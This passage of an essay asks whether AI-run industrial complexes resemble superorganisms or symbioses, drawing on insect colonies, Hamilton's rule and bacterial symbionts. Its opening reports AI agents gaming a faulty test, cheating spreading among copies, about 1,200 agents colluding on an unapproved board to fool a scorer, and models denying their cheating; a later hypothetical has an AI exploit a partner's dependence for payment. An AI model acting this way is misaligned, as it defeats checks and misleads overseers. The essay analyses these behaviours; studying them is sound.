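Among agents that were all copies of one OpenAI model, 7 percent cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception among the models tested, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

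An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but policing did not fully deter cheating. After seeing a cheat in the record, 59 of 172 agents still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

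Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. With one planted cheater and no warnings, the share of agents cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

These results are a good reason not to infer low conflict from identical weights. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so if one is prone to a bad habit, the others may be too. But the experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They also measured the spread of cheating, not willingness to help when it leaves the helper worse off, so they provide no data for the cooperation half of the table.

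Cooperation among agents isn't always good for the whole. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated against their task. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool a test's automatic scorer. Cancer cells can do something similar, as Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues note, when they signal to each other and together recruit a blood supply for the tumor. An investigator who counted only help between agents would score such cooperation as a success.

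An investigator also can't rely on asking the agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Scores would have to come from logs, meters and production records.

### Scores that change with circumstances

Even accurate scores might mislead if they came from a single month. Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues object that a fixed point on the chart makes a group look static, when cooperation and conflict often depend on circumstances. They call their alternative *contextual organismality*.

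Of the examples, the honeybee colony is the hardest to place on a fixed chart of cooperation and conflict, because its level of conflict changes over time. When a colony reproduces, its potential queens fight to the death, and the colony settles into cooperation only after one has won. Slime mold amoebas compete when food is plentiful and join together when they starve. An adult hawkmoth pollinates jimsonweed, doubling the plant's output of seeds and fruit, but its caterpillars eat the leaves.

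An industrial complex could easily vary as much. Suppose an investigator scores both complexes again during a heat wave that cuts their electricity by a fifth. If the trading complex's conflict score rises from 12 to 30 percent and the single-plan complex's rises only from 2 to 3 percent, the plan probably keeps conflict low. If the single-plan complex's score also jumps to 30 percent, its conflict was low before only because all its plants had enough electricity.

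Repeated scores could also show which circumstances affect cooperation and conflict, and what makes a complex sensitive to them. For instance, a chip shortage might disrupt cooperation more than a power shortage, or disputes might break out whenever old and new versions of the AI model run side by side during a replacement. Comparing several complexes would show whether they react in the same way.

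Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues suggest that stability is itself a sign of an organism. Pregnancy and autoimmune disease can increase conflict within a human body, but the body's cells keep cooperating across a wide range of conditions. So a complex that scores well in both an ordinary month and a heat wave has a better claim to be an organism than one with the same average score but large swings.

The most revealing time to measure a founding complex might be while it prepares a package. Its campuses could then have something new to compete for, because only the designs in the package will shape the next complex.

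## Comparing the complex with an insect colony

A honeybee colony can count as an organism even though its members are physically separate, so it is a natural comparison for an industrial complex with campuses in several places.

### From organism to superorganism

In a 1910 lecture, published the next year as *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that feeds itself, protects itself and produces others like it, and he argued that a colony does all three. A colony also resists merging with other colonies, grows to a size typical of its species, and can last 30 or 40 years, although its workers live three or four years at most.

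Wheeler matched the parts of the colony to the parts of an animal. The queen and the young males and females that will mate are the germ line, and the sterile workers and soldiers are the rest of the body. A newly mated queen corresponds to a fertilized egg, except that she can fly and choose where to settle.

In some species, young queens also set up nests nearby, each with a group of workers. Files of ants may walk between the old and new nests for some time before the new nest becomes independent. The Norwegian campus that got its chips from Texas was at a similar stage.

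Wheeler described a case in which the queen of one species enters the nest of another, the resident queen dies, and the resident workers raise the intruder's eggs. For a while the colony has the germ line of one species and the body of another. Then the old workers die off, and the intruder's offspring replace them. Something similar would happen if a new AI model took over a complex and slowly rebuilt its plants to new designs.

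Wheeler later used the word "superorganism" for such colonies. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno trace the idea's later history in *Revising the Superorganism* (2019). The termite specialist Alfred Emerson treated it mainly as an analogy that could guide research. It fell out of favor after the 1960s, when biologists came to prefer explanations based on genes. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober then revived it in a narrower form, in which a colony is a superorganism if selection between colonies outweighs selection among the insects within them.

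This revival left out most of Wheeler's interest in how a colony runs from day to day. The usual view now is that nobody runs it. In some *Pheidole* ants, for example, soldiers give off a chemical that stops larvae from becoming soldiers. If many soldiers die, there is less of the chemical, so more larvae become soldiers and the balance returns. Canciani and colleagues think this view underrates the control that a honeybee colony as a whole has over its members. On either view, no single bee holds a plan for the hive. A superorganism therefore doesn't need a central plan, and the lack of one isn't enough to rule out the trading complex.

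### What separates a superorganism from a society

Biologists generally treat an insect colony as more than a society when it has a reproductive division of labor, permanent castes and little conflict among its members. Under a reproductive division of labor, only some members produce the next generation. With permanent castes, workers and queens have different bodies and don't swap roles. Members of a wolf pack or a village cooperate a lot but have no permanent castes, so these groups are only societies.

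*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) summarizes a stricter test proposed by the biologist Jacobus Boomsma. Under this test, a colony becomes a superorganism only when its workers commit irreversibly to a non-reproductive role. They must do so before adulthood, by growing a different body, and must lose the ability to mate. (In ants, bees and wasps they may still lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males.) Boomsma also requires the colony to be *closed*, so that no new genes enter after one pair has founded it. He holds that no superorganism ever evolved from an *open* group, in which members can mate with outsiders.

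Bourke finds the test valuable but doubts that closure has to come first. Colonies might have started open and then closed gradually, as workers lost the organ that stores sperm and could no longer bring in genes from outside.

Bumblebees are a difficult case for Boomsma's account because biologists usually class their colonies as superorganisms, yet the workers still have a working sperm store. In *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* (2023), Zhuang, Colgan and colleagues report artificially inseminating 30 workers and 30 queens of the buff-tailed bumblebee. Twenty-five of the workers and 27 of the queens produced daughters. The colonies founded by workers passed through all the normal stages, but they averaged only 14 workers, compared with 137 in those founded by queens.

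Workers could also mate naturally, but only after being separated from their colonies. After a week alone, 31 of 90 workers mated when they met males, while none of the 90 that had stayed in their colonies did. In another experiment, physical contact with an egg-laying queen was enough to prevent all mating. So a bumblebee worker's commitment depends a lot on which bees are around her. Either bumblebee colonies aren't superorganisms, or commitment that the group enforces should count to some degree toward being one.

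I lean toward the second, partly because it gives a more useful test for machines. A software agent has no body that commits it to one role. The copy that balances the cooling system in the morning could prepare a package for a new complex that afternoon, with only its instructions changed. An ant can't do this because her caste is fixed while she is developing.

A colony can be a superorganism even if its workers change jobs. Honeybee workers feed the young, then build comb and process nectar, and finally forage. The important division is between workers and queens. In a founding complex with a single launch yard, the plan could enforce a similar division by barring every other campus from sending packages. This commitment would be like that of bumblebees, lasting only as long as the rule. The machinery is somewhat more committed than the software, since no instructions could make a gas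 turbine do a launch yard's job.

| | Do only some parts found new wholes? | Is the non-reproductive role permanent? | Is conflict low? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Bumblebee colony | Yes | Not fully | Until late in its life |
| Trading complex | No new wholes | No | No |
| Single-plan complex | No new wholes | No | Yes, in the scored example |
| Founding complex with one launch yard | Yes | Partly for machines, not for software | The definition leaves this open |

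Boomsma's closure requirement would be even harder to meet. The industrial equivalent of mating with an outsider is adopting someone else's chip design or AI model. A complex that never did this would meet the requirement, but it might fall behind its competitors.

### Hamilton's rule and worker policing

Sterile workers were a puzzle for evolutionary theory, because an animal with no offspring can't pass on a tendency to be sterile. The biologist William Hamilton's solution was that she can help relatives who carry the same genes. A costly form of help will spread if

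$$rb > c$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and $r$ is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the two are to share a version of a gene than two random members of the population. It is 1 for clones, 0.5 for a parent and child, and 0 on average for strangers.

The rule also explains why workers interfere with each other. A male honeybee develops from an unfertilized egg, so a worker can have sons without mating. She is related to her own son by 0.5 but to a brother, the queen's son, by only 0.25. Each worker would therefore do better genetically if the colony raised her sons instead of the queen's.

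Her fellow workers see less benefit in it. Honeybee queens mate with about 12 males on average, according to *Strength surpasses relatedness*, but ten makes the arithmetic easier. If the ten fathers contribute equally, one-tenth of a worker's sisters share her father and nine-tenths don't. She is related to the first group by 0.75 and to the second by 0.25, so her average relatedness to another worker is

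$$0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.30$$

Her relatedness to that worker's son is half of this, or 0.15. Her relatedness to a brother is 0.25, so she gains by eating another worker's egg if the colony then raises one of the queen's sons in its place. She can gain even if the colony raises fewer extra brothers than the number of eggs she eats. Eating ten worker-laid eggs is a loss of 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, which six extra brothers exactly offset, so she gains if the colony raises more than six.

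When all the workers in a colony have the same father, a worker is more closely related to another worker's son (0.375) than to a brother, so relatedness gives her no reason to police other workers' reproduction. With two fathers, she is on average equally related to both.

Honeybee workers police each other very effectively. According to the University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution*, workers kill 99 percent of the eggs that other workers lay, and about 99.9 percent of workers don't try to lay any. Laying is hardly worth the effort because other workers will almost certainly eat the egg.

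But relatedness may not be the main reason for policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* points out that workers of the hornet *Vespa crabro* police each other even though their queens mate only once. In most species of stingless bee, whose queens also mate once, all the males are the queen's sons. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) gives the alternative explanation that policing makes the colony more efficient. Workers busy laying eggs aren't doing other work, which harms the whole colony however closely its members are related.

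### Are copies of an AI model clones?

Copies of one AI model have identical weights, but that does not necessarily make them clones with a relatedness of 1. If it did, Hamilton's rule would favor helping whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost, and a complex run by copies would be more united than any beehive.

Bourke explains that even the closest insect family has conflicts that a clone lacks. Suppose a worker replaces her mother as queen. She loses nothing genetically, because she is related by 0.5 both to the siblings she used to raise and to the offspring she raises now. But the other workers now raise nieces and nephews, to whom they are related by only 0.25 or 0.375, so they have a reason to resist. In a clone all these values are 1, so it makes no genetic difference who reproduces.

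Hamilton's rule can also apply to machines. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, researchers evolved populations of 100 simulated robots for 500 generations. When each robot was paired with a clone of itself, the robots evolved to help their partners often. When the pairs were random, the robots rarely helped and even learned to avoid it. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) likewise found that altruism among simulated foraging robots depended on relatedness, cost and benefit.

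However, selection made those robots helpful. Over generations, programs whose robots did well left more copies. Being identical doesn't produce cooperation by itself. For example, when a chess program plays against a copy of itself, both sides try to win.

To apply the rule to a complex, we first have to decide what corresponds to genes. The weights are the obvious candidate, but an agent's instructions and stored notes also affect its behavior, and a complex can copy those too. If rival owners licensed the same model, one for a power plant and the other for a data center, the two copies would have identical weights but could still bargain against each other over electricity.

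Relatedness depends on whether agents that carry a particular difference tend to interact with others that carry it. Two agents can have most of their weights in common without being related in this sense, just as unrelated people share nearly all their DNA.

Suppose half the agents in a complex have been fine-tuned (trained further after the model was finished) to help their neighbors, and the rest haven't. If 90 percent of the helpers' neighbors are helpers, but only 10 percent of the other agents' neighbors are, then relatedness for this trait is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Help that leaves an agent with one fewer future copy will spread if it gives the neighbor more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 extra copies. If the complex moves its agents around until the figures are 60 and 40 percent, relatedness drops to 0.2 and the neighbor must gain more than 5 extra copies. With random neighbors, relatedness is 0 and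 help that reduces the helper's own copies can't spread, even if the fine-tuning changed only a tiny fraction of the weights.

This is a problem for the clone argument in the case where it seems safest, when every agent has the same weights, instructions and notes. There are then no other agents from which to calculate the second percentage, so relatedness is undefined rather than 1, and selection has no variant to favor.

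The rule also requires that helping affect how many offspring agents have. Both $b$ and $c$ count offspring, and an agent that runs a pump for an hour and then stops may have none to gain or lose. If engineers decide how many copies to run without considering which agents helped which, $b$ and $c$ are both zero. The rule is more useful for a trading complex, whose owners copy the AI systems that make money. An AI in such a complex that helped a neighboring plant at its own plant's expense could be copied less often as a result.

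If copies in a single-plan complex cooperate, it will probably be because of their training and instructions. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, suggests a comparison with people who have had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. The two hemispheres mostly keep working toward the same goals, which the essay attributes to a lifetime of being trained together. That explanation doesn't depend on kinship, and it would apply equally to two different models trained as a team.

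### An ant colony of near-clones

Real clones aren't as peaceful as the argument implies, either. In the ant *Cerapachys biroi*, workers reproduce without sex, and the average relatedness within a colony is 0.99. *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant* (Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues, 2013) reports that workers in laboratory colonies dragged nestmates out of the nest, held them down by the legs, and often killed them over hours or days.

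These colonies alternate between about 18 days of laying eggs and 16 days of foraging for the larvae. The larvae keep the cycle going because their presence shuts down the adults' ovaries. The researchers dissected 201 victims and found that over 92 percent belonged to an especially fertile type that makes up only about 5 percent of a colony. Most attacks came during the foraging phase, when the victims' ovaries should have been inactive but weren't. Genetic tests detected no differences between the victims and their attackers.

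The victims had failed to respond to a signal, probably because of differences in how their genes were switched on or off, and they threatened to disrupt the synchrony of the whole colony. So they weren't cheats with different genes. Teseo and colleagues compare the killings to an immune system destroying cancer cells.

An AI agent could go wrong in the same way. Two copies with identical weights may behave differently because one has a misleading note in its memory or has just watched a teammate get away with cheating, as in Vaid's experiments. A complex would need a way to find and stop such agents, even if no agent had anything to gain by misbehaving.

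*Cerapachys biroi* also lacks the first mark of a superorganism, because it has no queens and every worker reproduces at some point in her life. The ant colony closest to a set of perfect copies therefore lacks a mark that an ordinary beehive has, even though many of the bees are only half-sisters.

### Are human societies becoming superorganisms?

In *Human societal development*, Yohay Carmel hypothesizes that human society is undergoing a transition in individuality. The paper compares the past 12,000 years of history with the evolution of bodies and insect colonies. The largest political units have grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Hunter-gatherers had perhaps two to four occupations, and there are now several thousand. Since the first Mesopotamian cities, nearly 6,000 years ago, small groups have been almost unable to leave and survive without outside contact.

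Carmel concedes that human societies differ greatly from insect colonies in one respect. The first specialization to appear in insect colonies is between members that reproduce and members that don't, and human societies lack it despite having thousands of others. Carmel argues that they don't need it, because culture can reorganize a society by changing what people do, without changing who has children. The hypothesis makes testable predictions, such as that governments will win a growing share of court cases against individuals.

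Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, thinks that the biological theory no longer explains anything if the requirement for reproduction is dropped. Drawing on the biologist Daniel McShea, he says that something can succeed under selection by persisting, growing, or reproducing. An aspen clone that spreads faster than its neighbors succeeds by growing. But complex adaptations mostly come from reproduction, because many offspring give selection many variants to work on. Human societies sometimes found new ones, but far more often they just grow.

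McShea also objects that people belong to many groups that cut across each other, while a cell belongs to one body. Another of McShea's objections is that human specialization is mostly behavioral, and people can reverse it by changing jobs.

I think Nejad Kourki is clearly right that societies are not Darwinian individuals. Carmel's figures are good evidence that people have come to depend on each other, but not that societies reproduce. Nejad Kourki's argument is weaker against the claim that a society is an organism. Conflict is the bigger obstacle to that claim, as it was when Queller and Strassmann considered whether a city is an organism.

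Firms are even less like colonies than nations are. Employees have children, can resign, and may own shares in a competitor. Wheeler counted an ant colony's resistance to merging as a sign of its individuality, but firms often merge, as xAI did with SpaceX. A firm can reproduce by spinning off a new company, and a few do so repeatedly, but buying other firms, hiring and building are forms of growth rather than reproduction.

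If AI agents replaced the employees, one source of conflict would disappear, because the agents would have no families to support and no shares in a competitor. But the firm still wouldn't reproduce, and Nejad Kourki's objection would apply to it in full. The objection also applies to the single-plan complex. A founding complex could avoid it, but only if it founded new complexes fairly often. At one daughter a century, there would be very few new complexes for selection to act on.

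## Testing for obligate symbiosis between the parts

A power plant and a chip factory are as different as a tree and a fungus, so they are better compared to organisms in obligate symbiosis than to bees in a hive, most of which are relatives. In obligate symbiosis, different kinds of organism live in close association, and at least one can't live without the other.

It is tempting to call any obligate symbiosis a single organism, but that runs together three questions:

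1. Can each partner live without the other?
2. Do the partners pass to the next generation together?
3. Does something keep the conflict between them under control?

Co-transmission, the subject of question 2, matters because it can reduce conflict between partners. Helping a partner is worthwhile only if the benefit comes back to the helper or its relatives, which is more likely if the same two partners stay together, a condition biologists call *partner fidelity*. Queller and Strassmann explain that co-transmission extends fidelity into later generations, so help given now can benefit the helper's offspring. A 20-year contract between a data center and a power plant would provide fidelity without co-transmission, since neither owner would have to involve the other in its next project.

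### The aphid and *Buchnera*

Aphids feed on plant sap, which is rich in sugar but has very little of some essential nutrients. Nearly all aphids carry *Buchnera*, a bacterium that makes the missing amino acids and vitamins. In return, the aphid supplies sugars and the amino acids that *Buchnera* doesn't make (Liang, Dikow and colleagues, 2024, *Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts*). The bacteria live inside 60 to 80 huge cells in the aphid's body, according to *Genome sequence of the endocellular bacterial symbiont of aphids Buchnera sp. APS*.

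*Buchnera* can't live outside the aphid, and the aphid needs *Buchnera* for more than food. *Heritable symbiosis* (Bennett and Moran, 2015) reports that females deprived of the bacteria by antibiotics, heat or old age have few or no young, even on an adequate diet. Over about 150 million years of living with *Buchnera*, aphids have accumulated mutations that are harmless or useful when it is present but may be harmful without it.

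The bacteria pass from mother to offspring through the egg or, when the mother bears live young, into the early embryo. *Ontogenetic differences in localization of glutamine transporter ApGLNT1 in the pea aphid* describes how, during transfer to the embryo, the bacteria leave the mother's cells and lose the membrane that surrounded them there. Transmission from mother to offspring seems to have been very reliable. Liang and colleagues built a family tree from 72 *Buchnera* genomes, and its branches matched the classification of the aphids, as they would if the bacteria had rarely moved between aphid lineages.

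Life inside the aphid has also shrunk *Buchnera*'s genome. The 72 genomes range from about 412,000 to 646,000 DNA letters, compared with 4.6 million in its relative *E. coli*. Together they contain 684 different genes, but only 256 of these are found in every genome.

Bennett and Moran describe how such losses lead to further losses. Few bacteria pass to each offspring, and they don't exchange genes with outsiders, so harmful mutations can become permanent by chance. Hosts then evolve ways to compensate, which lets the bacteria lose still more. In mealybugs, for example, the bacteria have lost most of the genes for building their own outer envelope, and the insect's genome now contains genes for building it. Bennett and Moran call this an evolutionary "rabbit hole" because a host can rarely escape the dependence except by adding or replacing a symbiont.

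Queller and Strassmann count the aphid and *Buchnera* as one organism because neither can survive without the other and there is little or no known conflict between them. They give several reasons why conflict is so limited. *Buchnera* reaches the next generation only if the aphid reproduces. Only a few bacteria pass through the egg, which keeps them genetically uniform, so they have little to gain by competing with each other. *Buchnera* also has a reduced genome, with few genes it could use against its host.

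Bennett and Moran expect more conflict than this between aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria. A mutant that multiplied faster but made no nutrients could take over the bacteria inside one female, even if she then had fewer young. Bennett and Moran point out that aphids seem to restrain *Buchnera* with molecules much like those that insects use against infections. But aphids with such mutants would leave fewer descendants than other aphids, which strictly limits how selfish the bacteria can become. The case for calling the aphid and its bacteria one organism still holds if it requires only low conflict, not perfect harmony. Richards and Moran (2024), in *Symbiosis*, say that collaborations between species are never fully cooperative.

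### *Wolbachia* and the isopod

*Wolbachia* is another bacterium that lives inside insect cells and passes mainly from mother to offspring. *Symbiosis of intracellular bacteria Wolbachia with insects* (Shishkina and Gruntenko, 2025) reports that it infects about half of all insect species. *Wolbachia* can't live without a host, but most of its hosts can live and reproduce without it.

A symbiont can harm its host even when the two are transmitted together. Female hosts pass the bacterium *Wolbachia* to their offspring but males don't, so it gains nothing from helping a host produce sons. Some strains kill male embryos or larvae, and others turn genetic males into females. In many species, infected males can reproduce only with infected females, which gives those females an advantage and spreads the bacterium. *Wolbachia* can also be useful (one strain supplies bedbugs with vitamin B7), but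 Queller and Strassmann don't count it as part of its host, because conflicts between the two aren't well controlled. They suggest that it has kept more power than *Buchnera*, partly because it sometimes moves between hosts and can exchange genes.

The wasp *Asobara tabida*, which lays its eggs in fruit fly larvae, has come to depend on the bacterium *Wolbachia* to reproduce. Kremer, Charif and colleagues (2012) studied this wasp in *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*. After antibiotics remove the *Wolbachia*, females from a French strain produce no eggs, and females from a Canadian strain produce a few eggs, which die. No other species in the genus needs *Wolbachia* to make eggs, so the dependence is probably recent.

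The wasp may have gained very little from becoming dependent on *Wolbachia*. Removing the bacteria triggers widespread cell death in the ovaries, and researchers suspect that whatever helps *Wolbachia* persist in the wasp also altered the controls on egg development. Bennett and Moran point out that a host can become addicted even to a harmful microbe if the microbe is always present. A factory can come to depend on faulty equipment in the same way. If engineers spend years adjusting the control software to allow for a bad sensor, installing a good one may stop the production line.

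The isopod *Cymothoa exigua*, a relative of the woodlouse, creates a need for itself more directly. It enters a fish's mouth, damages the tongue until only a stump is left, and hooks itself onto the stump. The biologists who first described this proposed that the isopod served as a replacement tongue, and that a fish with a damaged tongue was better off with the isopod than without it. Even if that is true, it's a poor reason to call them one animal, because many fish never acquire an isopod, those that do may lose it as they grow, and the two breed separately. Queller and Strassmann conclude that the isopod is a harmful parasite, citing evidence of tissue damage, anemia and slower growth.

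### The conflict left in mitochondria

Mitochondria, the descendants of a swallowed cell, have lost most of their genes to the cell nucleus and can't live alone. But as Godfrey-Smith points out, they still reproduce partly on their own schedule. A cell normally copies its nuclear DNA once before dividing, while its mitochondria multiply and die all the time and end up in the two daughter cells more or less at random.

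Sexual reproduction makes this conflict harder to manage. If egg and sperm both contributed mitochondria, the two populations could compete inside the embryo. Inheritance from only one parent prevents that, but it also gives rise to the male-sterile plants, because mitochondria passed on only through the egg gain nothing from pollen. Many plants have evolved nuclear genes that restore male fertility, so a plant with good pollen may still carry both the mitochondrial genes that cause sterility and the nuclear genes that counteract them.

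The nucleus usually prevails in such conflicts. It has far more genes, and Bennett and Moran think it especially important that most of the genes controlling mitochondrial replication have moved there. *Buchnera* and similar bacteria still carry many of the genes for their own replication, and selfish mutations can arise in those genes. The industrial equivalent of the mitochondrial arrangement would be to let a factory run its own machinery but not decide how many factories like it to build.

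### How long could each partner last?

Biologists can use antibiotics to remove bacterial symbionts from a host and see whether it survives. For a chip factory, we can only estimate how long it would run if a partner suddenly disappeared. The industrial times below are rough and assume that the staff on the surviving side keep coming to work.

*Data center and power plant.* A typical data center has enough battery power for 5 to 15 minutes, which is long enough to start diesel generators, and enough fuel on site for perhaps a day or two. Colossus has much more battery storage. If each of its 720 Megapacks holds about 4 megawatt-hours, a full charge would be roughly 2,900 megawatt-hours. That could supply the 946 MW of computers in Colossus 2 for about three hours, or less if it also powered the cooling.

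A power plant that lost the data center could keep running indefinitely if it had a grid connection and other customers. With neither, it would have to stop generating almost at once, because nothing would be using the electricity. The turbines would be unharmed, though, and the owner of a mobile turbine could rent it to someone else.

*Chip factory and lithography supplier.* Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto wafers. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A factory that lost ASML could keep using its installed machines until they needed parts or repairs it couldn't provide. Full output might last for weeks or months, and reduced output for longer if engineers took parts from some machines to fix others. But nobody could equip another factory of the same kind. Similarly, an aphid without *Buchnera*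 may live for a while but leaves few or no young.

ASML could survive the loss of one chip factory because it sells to several chipmakers. It would be in serious trouble if it lost all of them, partly because its own machines contain chips.

*AI developer and chip designer.* Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, and other companies manufacture them. If Nvidia disappeared, an AI developer could keep using the chips it already had for some years, although it would probably fall behind competitors long before they wore out. It might also switch to another designer. Anthropic, for example, has used chips designed by Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia could lose any one developer and keep selling to the rest.

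| Pair | First partner without the second | Second partner without the first | Passed on together? | Conflict controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphid and *Buchnera* | Few or no young | Can't live | Yes | Yes, mostly |
| Data center and power plant | Minutes on batteries, a day or two on diesel | Indefinitely with other customers, seconds without | No | Partly, by contracts and regulators |
| Chip factory and ASML | Weeks or months at full output | Indefinitely with other customers | No | Partly, by contracts |
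| AI developer and chip designer | Some years on existing chips | Indefinitely with other customers | No, unless one company does both jobs | Partly, by contracts |

The dependence is unequal in all three industrial pairs. If the partners were separated, one would eventually fail, while the other would usually just lose a customer. The main exception is a purpose-built power plant with no grid connection.

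Survival time is also a poor measure of how tightly two partners are bound. The data center would fail long before the chip factory, but it could restart with electricity from any source, while the chip factory has no other supplier for its machines.

None of the pairs has reliable co-transmission. A new data center needs electricity, but it doesn't have to come from the plant that supplied the last one, and a new chip factory has to order its own lithography machines. Google comes closest, because it develops AI models and designs chips to run them, but even there people choose whether to pair the next model with the next chip.

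### Mutual dependence in the trading complex

Suppose the plants in a trading complex become so specialized that none can run without the others. This mutual dependence would not be enough to show that they had merged into one individual, and it can make conflict between them worse.

Imagine a data center that earns $10 million a day and has only one source of electricity, a power plant that earns $1 million a day and has no other customer. Each would fail without the other, but a day's shutdown would cost the data center ten times as much. The AI system running the plant could therefore demand another $3 million a day, and the data center would lose less by paying than by shutting down. The data center could refuse if it had a second supplier, so the plant's leverage comes from the same dependence that made the pair look like one individual.

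West and colleagues avoid this error because their standard requires negligible conflict as well as mutual dependence. The bees in a *Melipona* colony depend on each other to reproduce, but the colony doesn't meet the standard because 5 to 14 percent of them compete to become queens, which wastes labor. Some aphids carry a second bacterium, *Hamiltonella*. West and colleagues give this pair as a case of negligible conflict without mutual dependence, so it isn't a new individual either.

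Queller and Strassmann don't make dependence part of their definition, so an investigator who used it would still have to look for the conflict.

Contracts would reduce the conflict in a trading complex. They work somewhat like the sanctions used by legumes, which give more resources to the root bacteria that supply more nitrogen. West and colleagues observe that sanctions seem to be more common where partners don't inherit each other, since there is more conflict to resolve. But they doubt that sanctions can suppress enough conflict to produce a new individual, and the same doubt applies to penalty clauses in contracts. A trading complex is therefore an obligate partnership at most. Its industrial plants may be unable to run without each other, but they don't pass to the next generation together, and contracts only partly control the conflict between them.

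### Co-transmission in the founding complex

A founding complex can pass its partners on together, because one package can hold the AI weights and the designs for every kind of plant. Partners don't have to be fused to be passed on together. The European beewolf, a wasp, carries bacteria in her antennae and applies them to the chambers where her young develop. The larvae pick up the bacteria, which protect them from fungi. Queller and Strassmann call this co-transmission, although the bacteria don't travel in the egg. They also judge the conflict between wasp and bacteria to be controlled, but they leave the pair off their list of organisms, perhaps because one protective service isn't enough cooperation.

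If the package leaves out lithography machines and every new complex has to buy them from an outside company, that company isn't co-transmitted, however badly the complexes need it. Similarly, acacia ants aren't co-transmitted with the tree, because each young acacia has to attract its own.

The package's contents could also cause conflict. If it contained the weights of two rival AI models, they might compete for control of the new complex, much as mitochondria from two parents would compete in an embryo. Sending only one model would prevent that, but the models in the old complex might then compete to be sent. A founding complex with a single model and one agreed set of designs would avoid both problems. If its plants also needed each other and rarely competed for resources, it would match the aphid and *Buchnera* on all three questions.

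AI-run industrial complexes could also come to depend on one another without anyone having planned it. Suppose that old complexes routinely supply chips to the new ones they set up. Errors in the chip-factory designs passed to each new complex would then do no immediate harm, so nothing would remove them. After several generations of complexes, the files might no longer describe a factory that works, leaving the younger complexes permanently dependent on the older ones. Having a younger complex build a chip factory from its own files would test whether this had happened.

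## Testing whether the complex is a holobiont

An aphid has one main bacterial partner, but a human gut contains a great many species of microbes, and the operator of an industrial complex may likewise buy from thousands of firms. Some biologists have argued that a *holobiont*, a host together with all its microbes, is itself an individual. If they are right, an AI operator and its suppliers might together be an individual too.

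### From holobiont to hologenome

The biologist Lynn Margulis defined "holobiont" in 1991 as a compound of recognizable living partners. Biologists first used the term for a host with a single inherited symbiont, according to *The Hologenome Concept* (Moran and Sloan, 2015). Coral researchers later extended it to a host's whole microbial community.

In 2008 Ilana Zilber-Rosenberg and Eugene Rosenberg made the much bolder claim that natural selection acts on the holobiont as a unit. They called the genes of a host and all its microbes its *hologenome*. Seth Bordenstein and Kevin Theis, in *Host Biology in Light of the Microbiome* (2015), compared each of a host's microbes to a gene in the host's own genome. On this view, a kind of microbe can spread through a population of hosts much as a gene variant can.

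*Reconstitution and Transmission of Gut Microbiomes and Their Genes between Generations* reduces the theory to four principles:

1. All animals and plants are holobionts.
2. Interactions between host and microbes affect the fitness of the holobiont, often for the better.
3. Microbes pass from one generation to the next.
4. Changes in the genes of either the host or the microbes can lead to variation and evolution.

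Critics have mostly attacked the third.

### Why most microbes don't qualify

Moran and Sloan accept that hosts depend heavily on their microbes, but they deny that this shows the two evolved as a unit. For example, the vertebrate gut needs microbes to develop normally. That may only mean vertebrates adapted to something that was always there, the way many plants use day length to time their flowering.

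A characteristic set of partners is weak evidence too. Showerheads contain distinctive communities of microbes because only some of the microbes in water do well there, not because showerheads and microbes evolved together. Closely related animals often have similar gut microbes, but they may be picking up similar species from their surroundings.

Queller and Strassmann ask whether a host and its gut microbes could be an organism, and find that the combination lacks most of the conditions that favor one. The mix of species can change quickly when the host changes its diet. Most gut microbes don't pass from parent to offspring. In many invertebrates, they also spend a lot of time outside the host, so a trait that helps the host may harm them there. Many of the benefits to the host could be by-products, such as a waste chemical that it happens to be able to use. With so many species present,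 any of them might gain by doing a little less for the host and reproducing a little more.

*Holes in the Hologenome* (Douglas and Werren 2016) adds that a host may have a very faithful partnership with one microbe but is unlikely to have one with the whole community. Inheritance matters here because the link between a microbe's success and its host's weakens when parents don't pass the microbe on directly, as *Extended genomes* (Hurst 2017) argues.

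None of these critics denies that some partnerships qualify, the usual example being the aphid and *Buchnera*. Moran and Sloan call the theory's central claim "sometimes true, and sometimes false". They recommend first assuming that the partners have not evolved traits for the good of the whole, then looking for evidence that they have. This also seems a sensible starting point for suppliers.

### The defenders' reply

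Fifteen defenders, including Bordenstein and both Rosenbergs, replied that the critics had attacked a straw man. Theis, Dheilly and colleagues (2016), in *Getting the Hologenome Concept Right*, say that the holobiont is one unit of selection among several, and not necessarily the primary one. (The critics didn't invent the stronger version, though. Moran and Sloan quote the concept's originators calling it "the unit of natural selection".)

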